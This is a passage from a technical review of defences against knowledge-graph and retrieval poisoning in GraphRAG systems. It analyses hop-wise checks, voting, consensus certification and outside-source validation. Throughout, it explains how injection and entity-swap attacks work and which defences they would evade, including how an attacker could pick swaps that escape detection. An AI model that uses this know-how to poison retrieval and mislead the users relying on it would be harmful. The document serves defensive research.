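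If several candidates remain at the last hop, no later hop can rule any of them out, so the program picks the one whose evidence overlaps most with the evidence from earlier hops. In one failed case, the question was when the Old Trafford cricket ground opened. The graph gave both 1857, the true date, and 1860. The two tied on overlap, and the program chose 1860.

The program backtracks only when it gets stuck, which suggests a weakness that the paper doesn't test. Suppose Ana and Ben are both candidates for Film X's director, and the model lists Ben, the false one, first. The second hop finds that Ben was born in Oslo, so every hop has an answer and the repair ends. The new subgraph then contains only the false path. An attacker who knows the defence could try to cause this by choosing a false entity that already has the relation the next hop needs.

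### What the tests found

Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues tested HoG-GRAG on Microsoft GraphRAG and LightRAG, with two-hop questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue. For each system and dataset, they used 300 poisoned questions and 300 clean ones. The poisoned text followed GRAGPoison in adding a competing fact, with at least one false hop per question. They kept only questions the system first answered correctly, and the poisoned set included only those it got wrong after the attack.

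| System | Questions | Poisoned questions flagged | Right answer recovered, of those flagged | Right answer recovered, of all 300 | Clean questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft GraphRAG | MuSiQue | 82.67% | 72.58% | 60.0% | 7.67% |
| Microsoft GraphRAG | HotpotQA | 79.67% | 84.52% | 67.3% | 6.33% |
| LightRAG | MuSiQue | 77.33% | 69.83% | 54.0% | 9.33% |
| LightRAG | HotpotQA | 70.67% | 61.32% | 43.3% | 8.00% |

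The paper describes its recovery rates of 61.32% to 84.52% as covering most poisoned questions, but these percentages correspond to whole numbers of questions only if they are shares of the flagged questions. For example, 72.58% is 180 of the 248 flagged questions, but would be 217.7 of all 300 poisoned questions. Over all 300, the recovery rate is between 43% and 67%, which is still far better than paraphrasing did in the same study.

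Hop failures accounted for 71% to 84% of the flags on poisoned questions. This is surprising because the attack leaves the true facts in place, so it should mostly produce ambiguity. A likely reason is that both systems retrieved only the top five entities and top five relations, so the false facts and their supporting text could crowd out the true ones. Consistent with this, the most common repair step by far was to consult the full graph, which still contained the true facts.

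The repair reduced the subgraphs to 19% to 37% of their original size and removed 66% to 92% of the poisoned entities and relations. The defence added three to four GPT-5-mini calls per question.

### How many flags would be right

Half of the questions in this test were poisoned, but an operator would expect a much smaller share. If 1% of questions are poisoned, and the detector flags 80% of those and 8% of clean ones, then out of 10,000 questions it flags 80 of the 100 poisoned ones and 792 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only about 9% of the 872 flags are correct.

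A false flag matters less if the repair it triggers preserves the right answer. In the test, the system answered all 300 clean questions correctly before the full procedure and 97.67% to 99% of them afterwards, a loss of three to seven answers. Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues found no statistically significant loss at the 1% level. An exact version of their test gives a p-value of about 0.016 for the worst case, seven losses and no gains, which would be significant at the more common 5% level.

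When attacks are rare, even small losses on clean questions can outweigh the recovered answers. At the measured rates, if 1% of 10,000 questions were poisoned, the defence would correct 43 to 67 answers and make 99 to 231 correct ones wrong. It would improve overall accuracy only if more than 1.5% to 4.1% of questions were poisoned, depending on the system and dataset. These estimates assume that every poisoned question gets a wrong answer without the defence, and that the losses on clean questions weren't just variation between runs. An operator might still accept lower overall accuracy if the attacker's chosen answers would do more harm than ordinary mistakes.

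False flags could be more common in practice than in the test. Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues kept only clean questions that the system had answered correctly, which screened out most questions whose facts were missing from the graph. A missing fact causes a hop failure. The wording of a question can also break a chain. In *Query-Side Attacks on GNN-Based KGQA*, Kumar and Mishra (2026) reworded questions without changing their meaning or the graph. Accuracy in one graph-based system fell from 52.9% to 0.68%, although 74% of the retrieved subgraphs still contained the right answer. They didn't test HoG-GRAG, but a hop-wise check on such a subgraph could report a failure with no attacker involved.

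### When the attacker removes the true edge

HoG-GRAG's repair relies on the attacker leaving the true facts in the graph, as Liang and colleagues do in GRAGPoison, but a swap removes the true edge. The table shows what the check should return for the birthplace of Film X's director if the retriever returns the whole example graph. These are predictions from the algorithm, not test results.

| Graph | First hop | Second hop | Signal |
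|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Ana | Porto (right) | None |
| Ben added as a second director of Film X | Ana, Ben | Not reached | Ambiguity |
| Ana and Ben exchanged on the directed_by edges only | Ben | Oslo (wrong) | None |
| Porto and Oslo exchanged everywhere | Ana | Oslo (wrong) | None |
| Ana's birthplace deleted | Ana | None | Failure |

Each swap leaves exactly one candidate at every hop, so it triggers neither signal and the repair never starts. The repair wouldn't help even if it did start, because the full graph also contains the false edge and lacks a true one.

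For uniform swaps, this follows from the renaming argument for schema checks. Each hop returns as many candidates as it would have on the clean graph for the entity that Film X replaced. So the check should flag about as many questions as it would on a clean graph, if the replaced entity had the relations that the question asks about.

If the replaced entity lacked one of those relations, a signal can fire. LogicPoison groups cities with countries, so the name Porto might replace Norway. The graph then records a country's facts under "Porto", and a hop from Porto to its country finds no candidate. A selective swap can trigger a signal in a similar way. If the attacker makes Carla, a judge, the director of Film X, and the graph has no birthplace for her, the second hop fails. The program would flag the question but couldn't repair it, because no edge from Film X to Ana remains. An attacker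 with a copy of the graph can avoid this by choosing a replacement whose path is complete.

The injection test provides some support for the prediction, because in a few cases retrieval returned only the false fact. For a HotpotQA question about which conference a former basketball player's team competes in, the true answer is the Big 12 Conference, but the only candidate in the subgraph was the Mid-American Conference, so the detector raised no flag. In another case, the attack replaced the 1996 Las Vegas Bowl, an American football game, with the Rose Bowl. The second sub-question then became where the Rose Bowl was played, and the answer was the name of a stadium. Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues explain that the chain stayed intact because the false entity had the same type as the true one.

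No published work appears to test a hop-wise check against swapped entities. *Hop-Decayed Influence* (2026) reports a 94.44% success rate against HippoRAG 2 after changing 49 of 311,419 graph structures. It evaluates this attack against perplexity filtering and paraphrasing as defences.

### Ordered constraints on imperfect graphs

The closest experiment comes from research on accidental errors. *Don't Worry About Quality* (Ma, Qin and colleagues, 2026) presents CS-RAG, which also works through a question in order but falls back on text when the graph's evidence is unclear. A language model first turns the question into constraints with typed blanks, such as (Film X, directed by, ?person) and (?person, born in, ?city), and lists alternative wordings for each relation. For each constraint, the system collects edges around the known entity, keeps those whose relation fits, and scores them with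 a ranking model.

CS-RAG then decides whether the scores favour one candidate clearly enough to continue. It converts the scores into probabilities p that sum to 1, and calculates the effective number of candidates:

N = 1 / Σp².

If Ana and Ben are equally likely, N is 2. If Ana has a probability of 0.9 and Ben 0.1, N is 1 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2. If N is at or below a threshold, the candidates become starting points for the next hop. If N is above the threshold, the system searches the text for that constraint and carries no candidates forward. Ma and colleagues set the threshold at 1.5 for MuSiQue, 1.6 for 2WikiMultiHopQA and 2.0 for HotpotQA.

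A lone candidate always gives N = 1, the lowest possible value, so a swapped edge with no competitor passes. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a single wrong candidate can pass this way. Even on unattacked graphs, between 5% and 18% of the hops that passed had no candidate supported by the reference evidence, as judged by a language model.

To test CS-RAG on damaged graphs, Ma and colleagues altered each eligible triple with a probability of 10% to 50%. Their "spurious noise" condition uses three kinds of alteration. The first keeps the relation but replaces the head or tail with another entity, of the same type where the graph records types. In their example, Marie Curie's birthplace changes from Warsaw to Paris. Replacing the entity removes the true edge, as a selective swap does. The other two kinds make the relation vaguer or reverse its meaning.

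CS-RAG's accuracy stayed almost level as the damage increased, while LightRAG, HippoRAG 2, GFM-RAG and another path-based system got worse. But the results cover the three alterations together, so they don't show how CS-RAG handled same-type replacements alone. The replacements were also random, whereas an attacker would choose the edges and the new entities.

The source text may explain much of this stability. Ma and colleagues altered the graph but not the passages. CS-RAG's answering model reads passages, including those attached to the selected edges, so a false edge to Paris can still lead it to a sentence with the correct answer, Warsaw. When the system falls back on text, it searches only the passages the benchmark supplies for that question, which is easier than searching a whole collection. On MuSiQue, a strict threshold that sent about three-quarters of hops to the text gave 34.1%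 exact-match accuracy, compared with 25.7% for a loose threshold that sent about a fifth.

CS-RAG might therefore resist an attacker who can edit the graph store but not the documents. LogicPoison changes the documents themselves, so the passages would repeat the false facts and the fallback would probably offer no protection. Both are predictions from CS-RAG's design.

Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues tested HoG-GRAG with ready-made sub-questions from MuSiQue and from BREAK, a dataset of decomposed questions. An operator would have to generate the sub-questions, and the test didn't measure errors in that step. Across the five language models that Ma and colleagues tried as planners, 5.4% to 10.4% of plans contained at least one wrong constraint. The rates were highest on MuSiQue, which has more complex questions. A wrong sub-question could make HoG-GRAG raise a false flag or check edges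 that the question doesn't depend on.

### Telling a deletion from an ordinary gap

Deletion is the only edit to the example that leaves a hop empty, but ordinary gaps in the graph or in retrieval can also leave one empty. HoG-GRAG can narrow down the cause by checking the full graph. If Ana's birthplace is in the full graph but not in the retrieved subgraph, the retriever missed it. If it is in neither, the check can't distinguish a deleted edge from one the graph never contained.

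The printed repair procedure also seems to loop forever in this case. With the birthplace missing everywhere and no saved candidates, the program returns to the first hop, finds Ana again, and fails again at the second hop. The released code may include a limit that prevents this.

A deleted fact can sometimes be inferred from other edges. In *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built the BRINK benchmark to test whether systems do this. They mined rules from three graphs, then deleted facts that the rules could recover from the remaining triples. For example, a graph might no longer state that Jaxon Bieber is Justin Bieber's brother, but still record Jeremy Bieber as the father of both. GPT-4o answered 90% to 94% of the questions correctly when given the remaining path and the rule, so the evidence was sufficient.

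Full systems often missed the alternative path. On a graph of family relations, GoG, which was designed for incomplete graphs, included the target answer in 96% of its successful responses before the deletions and 28% after. On FB15K-237, the share fell from 57% to 23%. The other six systems also recovered fewer of the deleted answers. In about 70% of failures across the benchmark, the retriever never found the alternative path. In the rest, the model received the path but still answered wrongly. The systems used older models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Newer models may reason better over what they receive, but they can't use a path that the retriever doesn't return.

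Given these results, a failed hop is weak evidence of an attack, because a system can fail to find an answer that the graph still supports. HoG-GRAG's repair would probably miss such answers too, because its prompt accepts only facts stated explicitly in the evidence. If the prompt allowed inference, the repair could recover some deleted facts, but it would also count a path through a false edge as support.

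*Explore-over-Graph* (El Khatib and Difallah, 2026) uses patterns learned from the graph to fill its gaps, and reports better results than comparable methods on incomplete graphs, including BRINK's Wikidata graph. Such a method might restore Ana's birthplace without establishing why it was missing. It could also supply a plausible but wrong city, since AURA uses this kind of link prediction to generate its decoy edges.

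To use hop failures as an alarm, an operator would need to know how often they occur without an attack. Deleting random triples from a clean graph gives a poor estimate because real gaps are irregular, as Liu, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Debate over Mixed-knowledge*. A drop in accuracy is also hard to interpret because it can reflect missing evidence, the system's response to the gap, or the scoring method (*MissDiag*, 2026). For a particular missing edge, the operator would need evidence from outside the current graph, such as an earlier copy or the document that once supported the fact.

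## Redundant retrieval and voting across independent evidence

A system can retrieve the same fact from more than one place and compare the results. If one route from Film X leads to Porto and another leads to Oslo, at least one of them is wrong. If most routes agree, the system can accept the majority answer. The protection depends on how many of the routes a single edit can corrupt. The table lists four kinds of redundancy, with entries deduced from how the pipelines work.

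| Kind of redundancy | Edits it can expose | Edits that get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Several paths in one graph | A change to an edge on one path | A change to an edge or document that all the paths share |
| The graph and the text chunks | A direct edit to the graph store | An edit to the documents before extraction |
| Repeated extraction from the same documents | A direct edit to the graph store, or one model's misreading | False text, which every run reads |
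| Separately sourced collections | A change to one collection | A change to a source they all copied |

CS-RAG combines the graph with the passages by falling back to text. This would probably fail against LogicPoison, which changes the passages too.

Running the extraction again has the same limit. If a document now reads "Ben directed Film X", every competent extractor will return that triple. A second run could still expose an edge that someone wrote directly into the graph store, because nothing in the documents would reproduce it. Ordinary runs also differ, so the operator would need several runs on clean documents to learn how much disagreement is normal.

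### Paths that share an edge or a document

Two paths are edge-disjoint if they share no edges. By Menger's theorem, the largest number of edge-disjoint paths between two entities equals the smallest number of edges an attacker must remove to separate them.

Suppose the example graph also records that Ana was born in St Mary's Hospital and that the hospital is in Porto. Two edge-disjoint paths now run from Ana to Porto, one direct and one through the hospital, so the attacker has to cut two edges to disconnect Ana from Porto. But only one edge joins Film X to Ana, and cutting it disconnects Film X from Porto, however many paths run from Ana to Porto.

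A selective swap can exploit the same bottleneck. If the attacker replaces Ana with Ben on the directed_by edge, and the graph also records the hospital in Oslo where Ben was born, both paths from Ben lead to Oslo and so agree on the wrong answer.

Menger's theorem applies to paths regardless of what their relations mean. If Ana shot a film in Porto, that gives another path from her to the city but no evidence that she was born there. A defender should count only the paths whose relations imply the answer, and there are usually fewer of those. The retriever also has to find them, which it often failed to do in the BRINK tests.

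The theorem also counts the edges an attacker must change, whereas an attacker who edits text needs to change documents. The sentence "Ana was born in St Mary's Hospital in Porto" could produce all three edges between Ana and the city. Changing its last word to "Oslo" would redirect both paths, so the paths are edge-disjoint but not independent.

A better measure is the fewest documents an attacker must change to break every path, but Menger's equality doesn't hold for it. Suppose three two-hop paths draw their edges from documents 1 and 2, documents 2 and 3, and documents 1 and 3. Any two of the paths share a document, so no two are independent. But each document supports only two of the paths, so the attacker must change two documents to break all three.

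An attacker can swap two entities throughout the graph without cutting any edges. For example, if the attacker exchanges Porto and Oslo everywhere, the number of edge-disjoint paths stays the same, but both of Ana's paths now end in Oslo.

### What a majority vote gains

Suppose a system divides its evidence into five groups, answers the question from each group separately, and takes the majority answer. Each group has a 0.2 probability of being corrupted, and all corrupted groups give the same wrong answer. If the groups are independent, the probability that at least three are corrupted is

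10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058.

| Evidence | Probability of a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| One group, no vote | 20% |
| Five independent groups | 5.8% |
| Five groups that all copy one source | 20% |
| Five groups after a uniform swap that changes the answer in each | 100% |

Eleven independent groups would lower the probability to about 1.2%. But if all the groups copy one source, they are right or wrong together, so adding more doesn't help. If the groups share a source half the time, the probability is (0.2 + 0.058) / 2, or about 13%.

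After a uniform swap of Porto and Oslo, every group gives Oslo as the birthplace of Film X's director. The vote is unanimous, so an operator who treats agreement as a sign of reliability would trust the wrong answer more. Voting should work better against a selective swap if the attacker has changed only a minority of the groups. No published study has tested either prediction.

### RobustRAG's isolated answers

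*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, the best-known voting defence for RAG, and presents it as the first defence with a provable guarantee against corrupted passages. RobustRAG works on text passages, not on a graph.

RobustRAG puts each retrieved passage, or each small group of passages, into a separate prompt and asks the model to answer from that alone. It discards any reply of "I don't know" and extracts keywords from the other answers, so that "Porto" and "She was born in Porto" both count as votes for Porto. Each keyword counts once per answer, so one malicious passage can add at most one to any count. From n answers, RobustRAG keeps the keywords that appear in at least min(αn, β) of them, with α = 0.2 and β = 3 for short answers. The model then answers the question from these keywords without seeing any passage.

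Another version combines the passages while the model writes. At each step, the program adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token across the separate prompts. If the highest total is far enough above the second-highest, the program uses that token. Otherwise, it uses the token the model would choose with no retrieved text.

The guarantee is simplest for multiple-choice questions. Suppose an attacker adds k′ passages to the retrieved set. The right answer is safe if, among the honest passages that remain, it leads the runner-up by more than k′ votes. For example, two malicious passages might displace two honest ones from a set of ten. If six of the remaining eight passages give Porto and two give Oslo, Porto leads by four, so two malicious votes can't change the result.

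Xiang and colleagues work out which keywords the attacker could add to the final list or keep off it. They run the model on every possible list and certify the question only if every answer is correct. The result holds even against an adaptive attacker who knows the whole system. However, the calculation needs the clean passages and the reference answer, so operators can use it to evaluate the defence on a test set but not to check whether a particular live answer is safe.

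### What the guarantee costs

Xiang and colleagues used 100 questions from each question-answering dataset, with ten passages per question from Google Search. Certified accuracy is the share of questions that the system will answer correctly whatever the attacker writes in one passage. The table gives results for the Mistral 7B model.

| Questions | How RobustRAG combines answers | Accuracy without attack | Certified, one passage added | Certified, one passage changed |
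|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | Majority vote | 81% | 71% | 59% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | Keywords | 71% | 38% | 28% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | Next tokens | 62% | 37% | 23% |
| Natural Questions | Keywords | 61% | 26% | 20% |
| Natural Questions | Next tokens | 62% | 29% | 13% |

The last column is closest to an entity swap, because a swap changes passages that the system already holds. Certified accuracy is lower there because the attacker can choose which uncorrupted passage to remove. Changing a passage can both remove a vote for the right answer and add one for a wrong answer.

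Ordinary RAG answered 69% of the short RealtimeQA questions correctly, so the keyword version did not lower accuracy there, while the token version lowered it by seven points. With GPT-3.5, the keyword version lowered accuracy on the same questions from 65.4% to 56.4%. It also lowered the average quality score for generated biographies from 76.6 to 59.4 out of 100. Putting three passages in each group removed the token version's seven-point loss but lowered its certified accuracy. Queries took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as with ordinary RAG.

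RobustRAG did better against a real attack than the certified figures suggest, because those figures allow for the worst possible passage. When Xiang and colleagues added one PoisonedRAG passage, ordinary RAG gave the attacker's answer to 80% of the short RealtimeQA questions. The keyword version of RobustRAG did so for 15% and the token version for 11%.

The guarantee disappears once half of the passages are malicious. *MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) later tested RobustRAG with every passage corrupted. On the paper's four datasets, RobustRAG scored below ordinary RAG with GPT-4o-mini and above it with Qwen3 8B, but with both models it did much worse than using no retrieved text at all. LogicPoison changes the names that most documents mention, so it could easily corrupt more than half of the retrieved passages.

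### Voting on questions with several hops

Xiang and colleagues tested only single-hop questions. If one passage names the director of Film X and another gives Ana's birthplace, RobustRAG puts them in separate prompts, and neither prompt contains enough to answer the full question. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such a question into single-hop sub-questions and applying the defence to each.

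Splitting the question also makes voting more reliable under the earlier model. Suppose each of five groups has evidence for both hops, and each hop in each group has an independent 0.2 probability of being corrupted. A group that answers the whole question is then wrong with probability 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, and a vote on the final answers is wrong about 25% of the time. If the system votes on each hop separately, each vote is wrong 5.8% of the time, and at least one of the two is wrong about 11% of the time. These figures assume that the corrupted groups agree with one another and that the system splits the question correctly.

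### Later guarantees based on consensus

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) selects a consistent set of documents instead of counting keywords. The model first answers the question from each document separately. A natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies whether one text supports or contradicts another, then compares every pair of answers. The method builds a graph with documents as nodes and contradictions as edges, and finds the largest set of documents with no contradictions among them. If several sets tie, it chooses the one with higher-ranked documents, on the grounds that attackers find it harder to reach the top of search results.

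If the NLI model makes no errors and fewer than half of the documents are malicious, the selected set is exactly the honest documents. For an imperfect NLI model, Shen and colleagues prove that the probability of selecting no malicious document approaches 1 as the number of documents grows, provided the attacker corrupts at most a fifth of them and the model's error rates stay within certain limits.

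Those limits are strict. With 20 documents, four of them malicious, the formulas allow the NLI model to find a false contradiction between two honest answers only about 3% of the time, and to miss about 16% of contradictions between honest and malicious answers. The model Shen and colleagues used is about 91% accurate on a standard benchmark and 70% accurate on a deliberately hard one. It may make fewer errors on short factual answers, but the benchmark scores alone don't establish that the conditions hold.

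Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, look for consensus among embeddings. Their program forms every subset of n passages from the K it retrieved and turns each subset into a vector. It then finds the smallest ball, centred on one of these vectors, that contains more than half of them. The passages behind the central vector provide the evidence. The method relies on clean subsets being in the majority:

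C(K − ε, n) > ½ C(K, n),

where ε is the number of poisoned passages and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With ten passages and subsets of two, 28 of the 45 subsets are clean if two passages are poisoned, which is enough, but only 21 are clean if three are poisoned. With subsets of three, even two poisoned passages are too many, because only 56 of the 120 subsets are clean.

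On the MS MARCO dataset, with 20% of the retrieved passages poisoned, PRA-RAG answered 71% of questions correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 1%. But it guarantees only a limit on how far the combined embedding can move, not that the answer stays correct. A type-preserving attack could therefore change the city in an answer with only a small movement, because "Ana was born in Porto" and "Ana was born in Oslo" probably have similar embeddings. Tan and colleagues also say that certification doesn't need clean and poisoned passages to be clearly separated, but they later assume separability to argue that the centre stays with the clean passages.

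Other recent methods are designed to provide guarantees at different points in the pipeline. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) defends the retrieval stage and gives sufficient conditions for robustness, while *RAGSentinel* (2026) proposes a certifiable form of geometric consensus.

### Why the guarantees don't cover graph edits

RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG and PRA-RAG all assume a limit on how many retrieved passages the attacker can corrupt. None of their guarantees covers edits to a knowledge graph, and there appears to be no certified defence for GraphRAG.

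One changed document can alter many edges. If a retriever returns ten triples and six come from a single article, an attacker who edits that article controls most of the evidence. Liang and colleagues found that one poisoned text can affect several questions at once because the questions share parts of the graph.

An operator could restore the limit by dividing the documents into groups before extraction and building a separate graph from each. One edited document could then affect only one graph, and the system could vote across the graphs under RobustRAG's conditions. An attacker who can write to every graph store would still defeat the vote, so each store would need its own password.

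This design would lose much of the benefit of GraphRAG, which is linking facts from different documents. If the operator randomly assigns documents to five groups, the two documents needed to answer a question will be in the same group only one time in five. For three documents, the chance is one in 25. Voting hop by hop would avoid the problem, but only for facts that several groups contain. If a single document gives Ana's birthplace, one graph has an answer and the other four have none, so the attacker only needs to edit that document.

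### How often programs detect contradictions

Several defences depend on noticing that two documents disagree. In *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Li and Chen (2026) measured how often a small NLI model does this. They built collections of about 800 to 1,000 documents and paired half of their questions with fluent false documents written in the style of PoisonedRAG. The model then labelled pairs of documents as supporting each other, contradicting each other or neither. Precision is the share of labels that were right, and recall is the share of true relations that the model found.

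| Dataset | Contradiction, precision | Contradiction, recall | Support, precision | Support, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Natural Questions | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The model missed about four-fifths of the contradictions, and about a third of those it reported were wrong. If five honest documents contradict one false document, and the model has an independent 20% chance of catching each contradiction, it has a 67% chance of catching at least one. In practice, the errors are likely to be related, because the same wording can cause the same mistake each time.

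These recall figures may understate how well NLI works. Li and Chen count any pairing of a factual document with a false one as a contradiction. If they included pairs about different questions, "neither" would often have been the sensible label. Moreover, ReliabilityRAG compares short answers to the same question, which should be easier than comparing whole documents.

Even perfect detection of contradictions wouldn't establish which of two documents is false. Li and Chen's system, TrustPropRAG, gives each document i a trust score τᵢ between 0 and 1. For each contradiction between documents i and j, it tries to minimise (τᵢ + τⱼ − 1)². Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 reduce this to zero, but so do 0.1 and 0.9, or 0.5 and 0.5. The system therefore also uses people's ratings of some documents as reliable or unreliable. It spreads these ratings through the graph by giving similar scores to documents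 that support each other or come from the same source.

With feedback on 30% of the documents, TrustPropRAG raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on MS MARCO and Natural Questions from 31% to 49%. Using the feedback directly, without spreading it, gave 36%. Part of the improvement came from an unusually helpful set-up in which no source contained both true and false documents. Li and Chen simulated the sources because the datasets don't record them. Without the source links, accuracy was 44%.

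Li and Chen also tested 100 questions on which real web pages disagreed, with no injected text. TrustPropRAG answered 59% correctly, compared with 56% for ReliabilityRAG and 48% for ordinary RAG. All these tests used text passages and short factual answers, and Li and Chen leave multi-hop questions to future work.

### MIRAGE's graph of claims

Eletter and colleagues' defence, MIRAGE, treats individual sentences as claims and compares them. It pairs sentences from different passages if they share enough words, then uses an NLI model to link those that support or contradict each other. It also searches for evidence against the highest-ranked claims. After removing claims that fit poorly with the rest, it checks whether the remaining set has few enough contradictions and comes from enough different websites. If so, the language model answers from those claims; otherwise, it answers from memory.

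Eletter and colleagues tested MIRAGE on long answers, with passages that GPT-4o-mini had altered to contain errors. Some alterations changed a single name, date or place, while others reversed a claim, slanted the framing or invented details. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's average factuality scores out of 100 and the share of queries that passed MIRAGE's check. With no retrieval, GPT-4o-mini scored 75.9.

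| Retrieved passages | Ordinary RAG | MIRAGE | Queries that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.3 | 87.6 | 87.2% |
| Half altered | 53.9 | 83.4 | 48.6% |
| All altered | 39.9 | 78.0 | 0% |

When every passage was false, MIRAGE protected the answer by ignoring them. That works for public facts the model learned in training, but if the question were about an operator's private documents, the model would have little or nothing else to answer from.

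MIRAGE's NLI model was more reliable than the one Li and Chen used. It agreed with human judges on 90.7% of 150 sentence pairs and found 71% of the pairs that the judges marked "unsupported". But the tasks differ, because MIRAGE compares single sentences that already share words, and "unsupported" is a broader label than "contradictory".

MIRAGE could detect some selective swaps. "Ana was born in Porto" and "Ana was born in Oslo" share four of their five words, so the program would probably compare them, and the NLI model could detect a contradiction. It might not detect one between "Ana directed Film X" and "Ben directed Film X", because a film can have two directors.

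After a uniform swap, the documents would agree with one another as much as they did before the attack. In Eletter and colleagues' test, by contrast, the program rewrote each altered passage separately, so the errors could conflict. They acknowledge that misinformation repeated across sources may look trustworthy. MIRAGE would therefore probably accept uniformly swapped passages at about the same rate as clean ones, unless its search for contrary evidence reaches documents the attacker hasn't changed. This is a prediction, because they tested MIRAGE only on text.

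### Voting among separate organisations

Redundancy is strongest when different parties collect their documents separately. In *Combating Knowledge Corruption in Agent Systems*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) propose SecureCollaRAG, a system for several cooperating participants. They describe it as Byzantine-tolerant, meaning it should keep working even if some participants send false information or coordinate their lies. A graph neural network scores the credibility of documents so that the system can check where they came from. The paper reports that the system resists attackers even when participants hold different kinds of data. The attackers it considers poison documents, and it doesn't claim a guarantee for edits to knowledge-graph edges.

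Separate participants may still share a source. If five organisations each build their own graph from the same swapped copy of an encyclopaedia, all five will report that Ana was born in Oslo, even though each is honest.

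## Comparing the graph with trusted sources and recording where each fact came from

If several organisations have copied the same encyclopaedia after a swap attack, they can discover the error only by consulting a source that doesn't derive from the corrupted version, such as a language model's memory, a public knowledge graph, a web search, or a copy saved before the attack. These sources can expose even a uniform swap.

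### What an outside fact adds

Schema rules, structural scores and votes all miss an attack that swaps two names everywhere in the graph, because they treat names as interchangeable labels. Comparing the graph with an outside record can reveal the swap, because changing the graph doesn't change the record. If an attacker swaps Porto and Oslo, the graph lists Oslo as Ana's birthplace, but the record still lists Porto.

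A small number of outside facts can be enough to detect a uniform swap of common names, because the swap changes so much of the graph. Suppose an operator picks 50 facts at random, verifies them by hand, stores them offline, and looks them up in the graph after every rebuild. If a swap has changed 10% of the graph's facts, the chance that none of the 50 was changed is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A selective swap is much harder to catch this way. If the attacker changes 20 edges out of 100,000, the chance that the 50 facts include one of them is only about 1%.

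The conflicts can also help the operator repair the graph. If the trusted facts give Porto wherever the graph gives Oslo, and Oslo wherever it gives Porto, the operator can work out that the two were swapped and undo it. This works only if the attacker replaced every mention.

### Checking answers against the retrieved text alone

Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, measured how well a defence finds swapped entities without any outside source. Their "evaluation agent" is a program that scores the retrieved documents and the answer together:

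T = 0.4F + 0.35C + 0.25(1 − P)

F measures how strongly the documents support the answer, according to an NLI model. C measures how well the documents agree with one another. P is the estimated probability of poisoning, based on suspicious phrases, odd formatting, contradictions within and between documents, and embeddings that lie far from the rest. If P exceeds 0.7, the program lowers T further, by up to 40%. It flags anything with a T below 0.5.

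Giri and colleagues tested the agent on TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose correct answers are often counterintuitive, and on 40 rules for writing secure software. For both, they asked every question once with clean documents and once with 30% of the documents poisoned. The table gives the share of poisoned samples that the agent flagged.

| Attack | TruthfulQA (15 poisoned) | Secure-coding rules (12 poisoned) |
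|---|---|---|
| Adding an instruction to the model | 100% | 100% |
| Adding a contradicting statement | 53.3% | 0% |
| Adding misleading qualifiers | 20.0% | 0% |
| Swapping entities or numbers | 0% | 58.3% |

The agent missed every swap on TruthfulQA, and in two repeat runs it found one out of 30. With so few samples, the true detection rate could be as high as 20%. Samples also count as missed if the retriever never returned the poisoned document.

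Swaps were easier to find among the coding rules. Giri and colleagues suggest this is because changing a precise identifier or value made the documents contradict one another. The agent found seven of the 12 poisoned samples but also flagged 17 of the 68 clean ones, so only 29.2% of its flags were correct. Some of the false alarms may have come from clean questions that retrieved a swapped rule alongside the right one.

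F doesn't help against a swap. If a document falsely says Ana was born in Oslo and the model answers "Oslo", the document fully supports the answer. When Giri and colleagues scored a mixture of attacks with F alone, they detected none. They conclude that finding swaps requires knowledge from outside the documents, and propose adding a source such as Wikidata. Their tests used ordinary text retrieval, with no graph.

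### The model's own memory

The easiest outside source to consult is the answering model, which may have learned in training where Ana was born. GraphRAG prompts usually include an instruction to rely on the retrieved evidence, so two teams tried relaxing that instruction.

Liang and colleagues removed part of the prompt that kept the model from using its own knowledge. GRAGPoison's success rate fell by 5.8 points on medical questions and by between 0.9 and 2.2 points on the other three question sets. They didn't ask the model to check the evidence against its memory, because they had found that GraphRAG tends to favour the retrieved material anyway.

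Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues also tried letting the model use its own knowledge as a defence. The attack still succeeded on every question with Microsoft GraphRAG, and on 96.33% of MuSiQue questions and 98.67% of HotpotQA questions with LightRAG. They tested only questions on which the attack had already worked, so the defence corrected at most 11 of 300 answers.

Both tests used injected text. Xiao and colleagues argue, but don't measure, that the model's memory wouldn't stop LogicPoison either, because people use GraphRAG for specialised questions that a model can't answer alone and the prompts restrict it to retrieved content. Their argument is reasonable for an operator's private documents, but they tested the attack on public benchmarks, where the model may well know many of the answers. A uniform swap could still be harder to resist than an injection, because the retrieved text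 no longer contains the true fact beside the false one.

A model can't use its memory to check facts that were never public. If Ana is an employee and the question is which office she works in, the model has nothing to compare with the graph. A name it recognises could even mislead it, if an employee of a private company shares a name with a famous director.

Recent facts cause a different problem. If a company moved its headquarters last month, a model trained last year will have learned the old address. Telling the model to prefer what it learned in training would make it reject true updates like this one, which retrieval was meant to supply. Telling it to prefer newer documents makes attacks like GRAGPoison and KEPo easier, because they present false facts as recent changes.

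### Asking a model to validate each triple

With a relaxed prompt, the model still has to recall a fact while reading evidence against it. An operator can instead show a model one triple at a time, without the retrieved evidence, and ask whether the triple is true.

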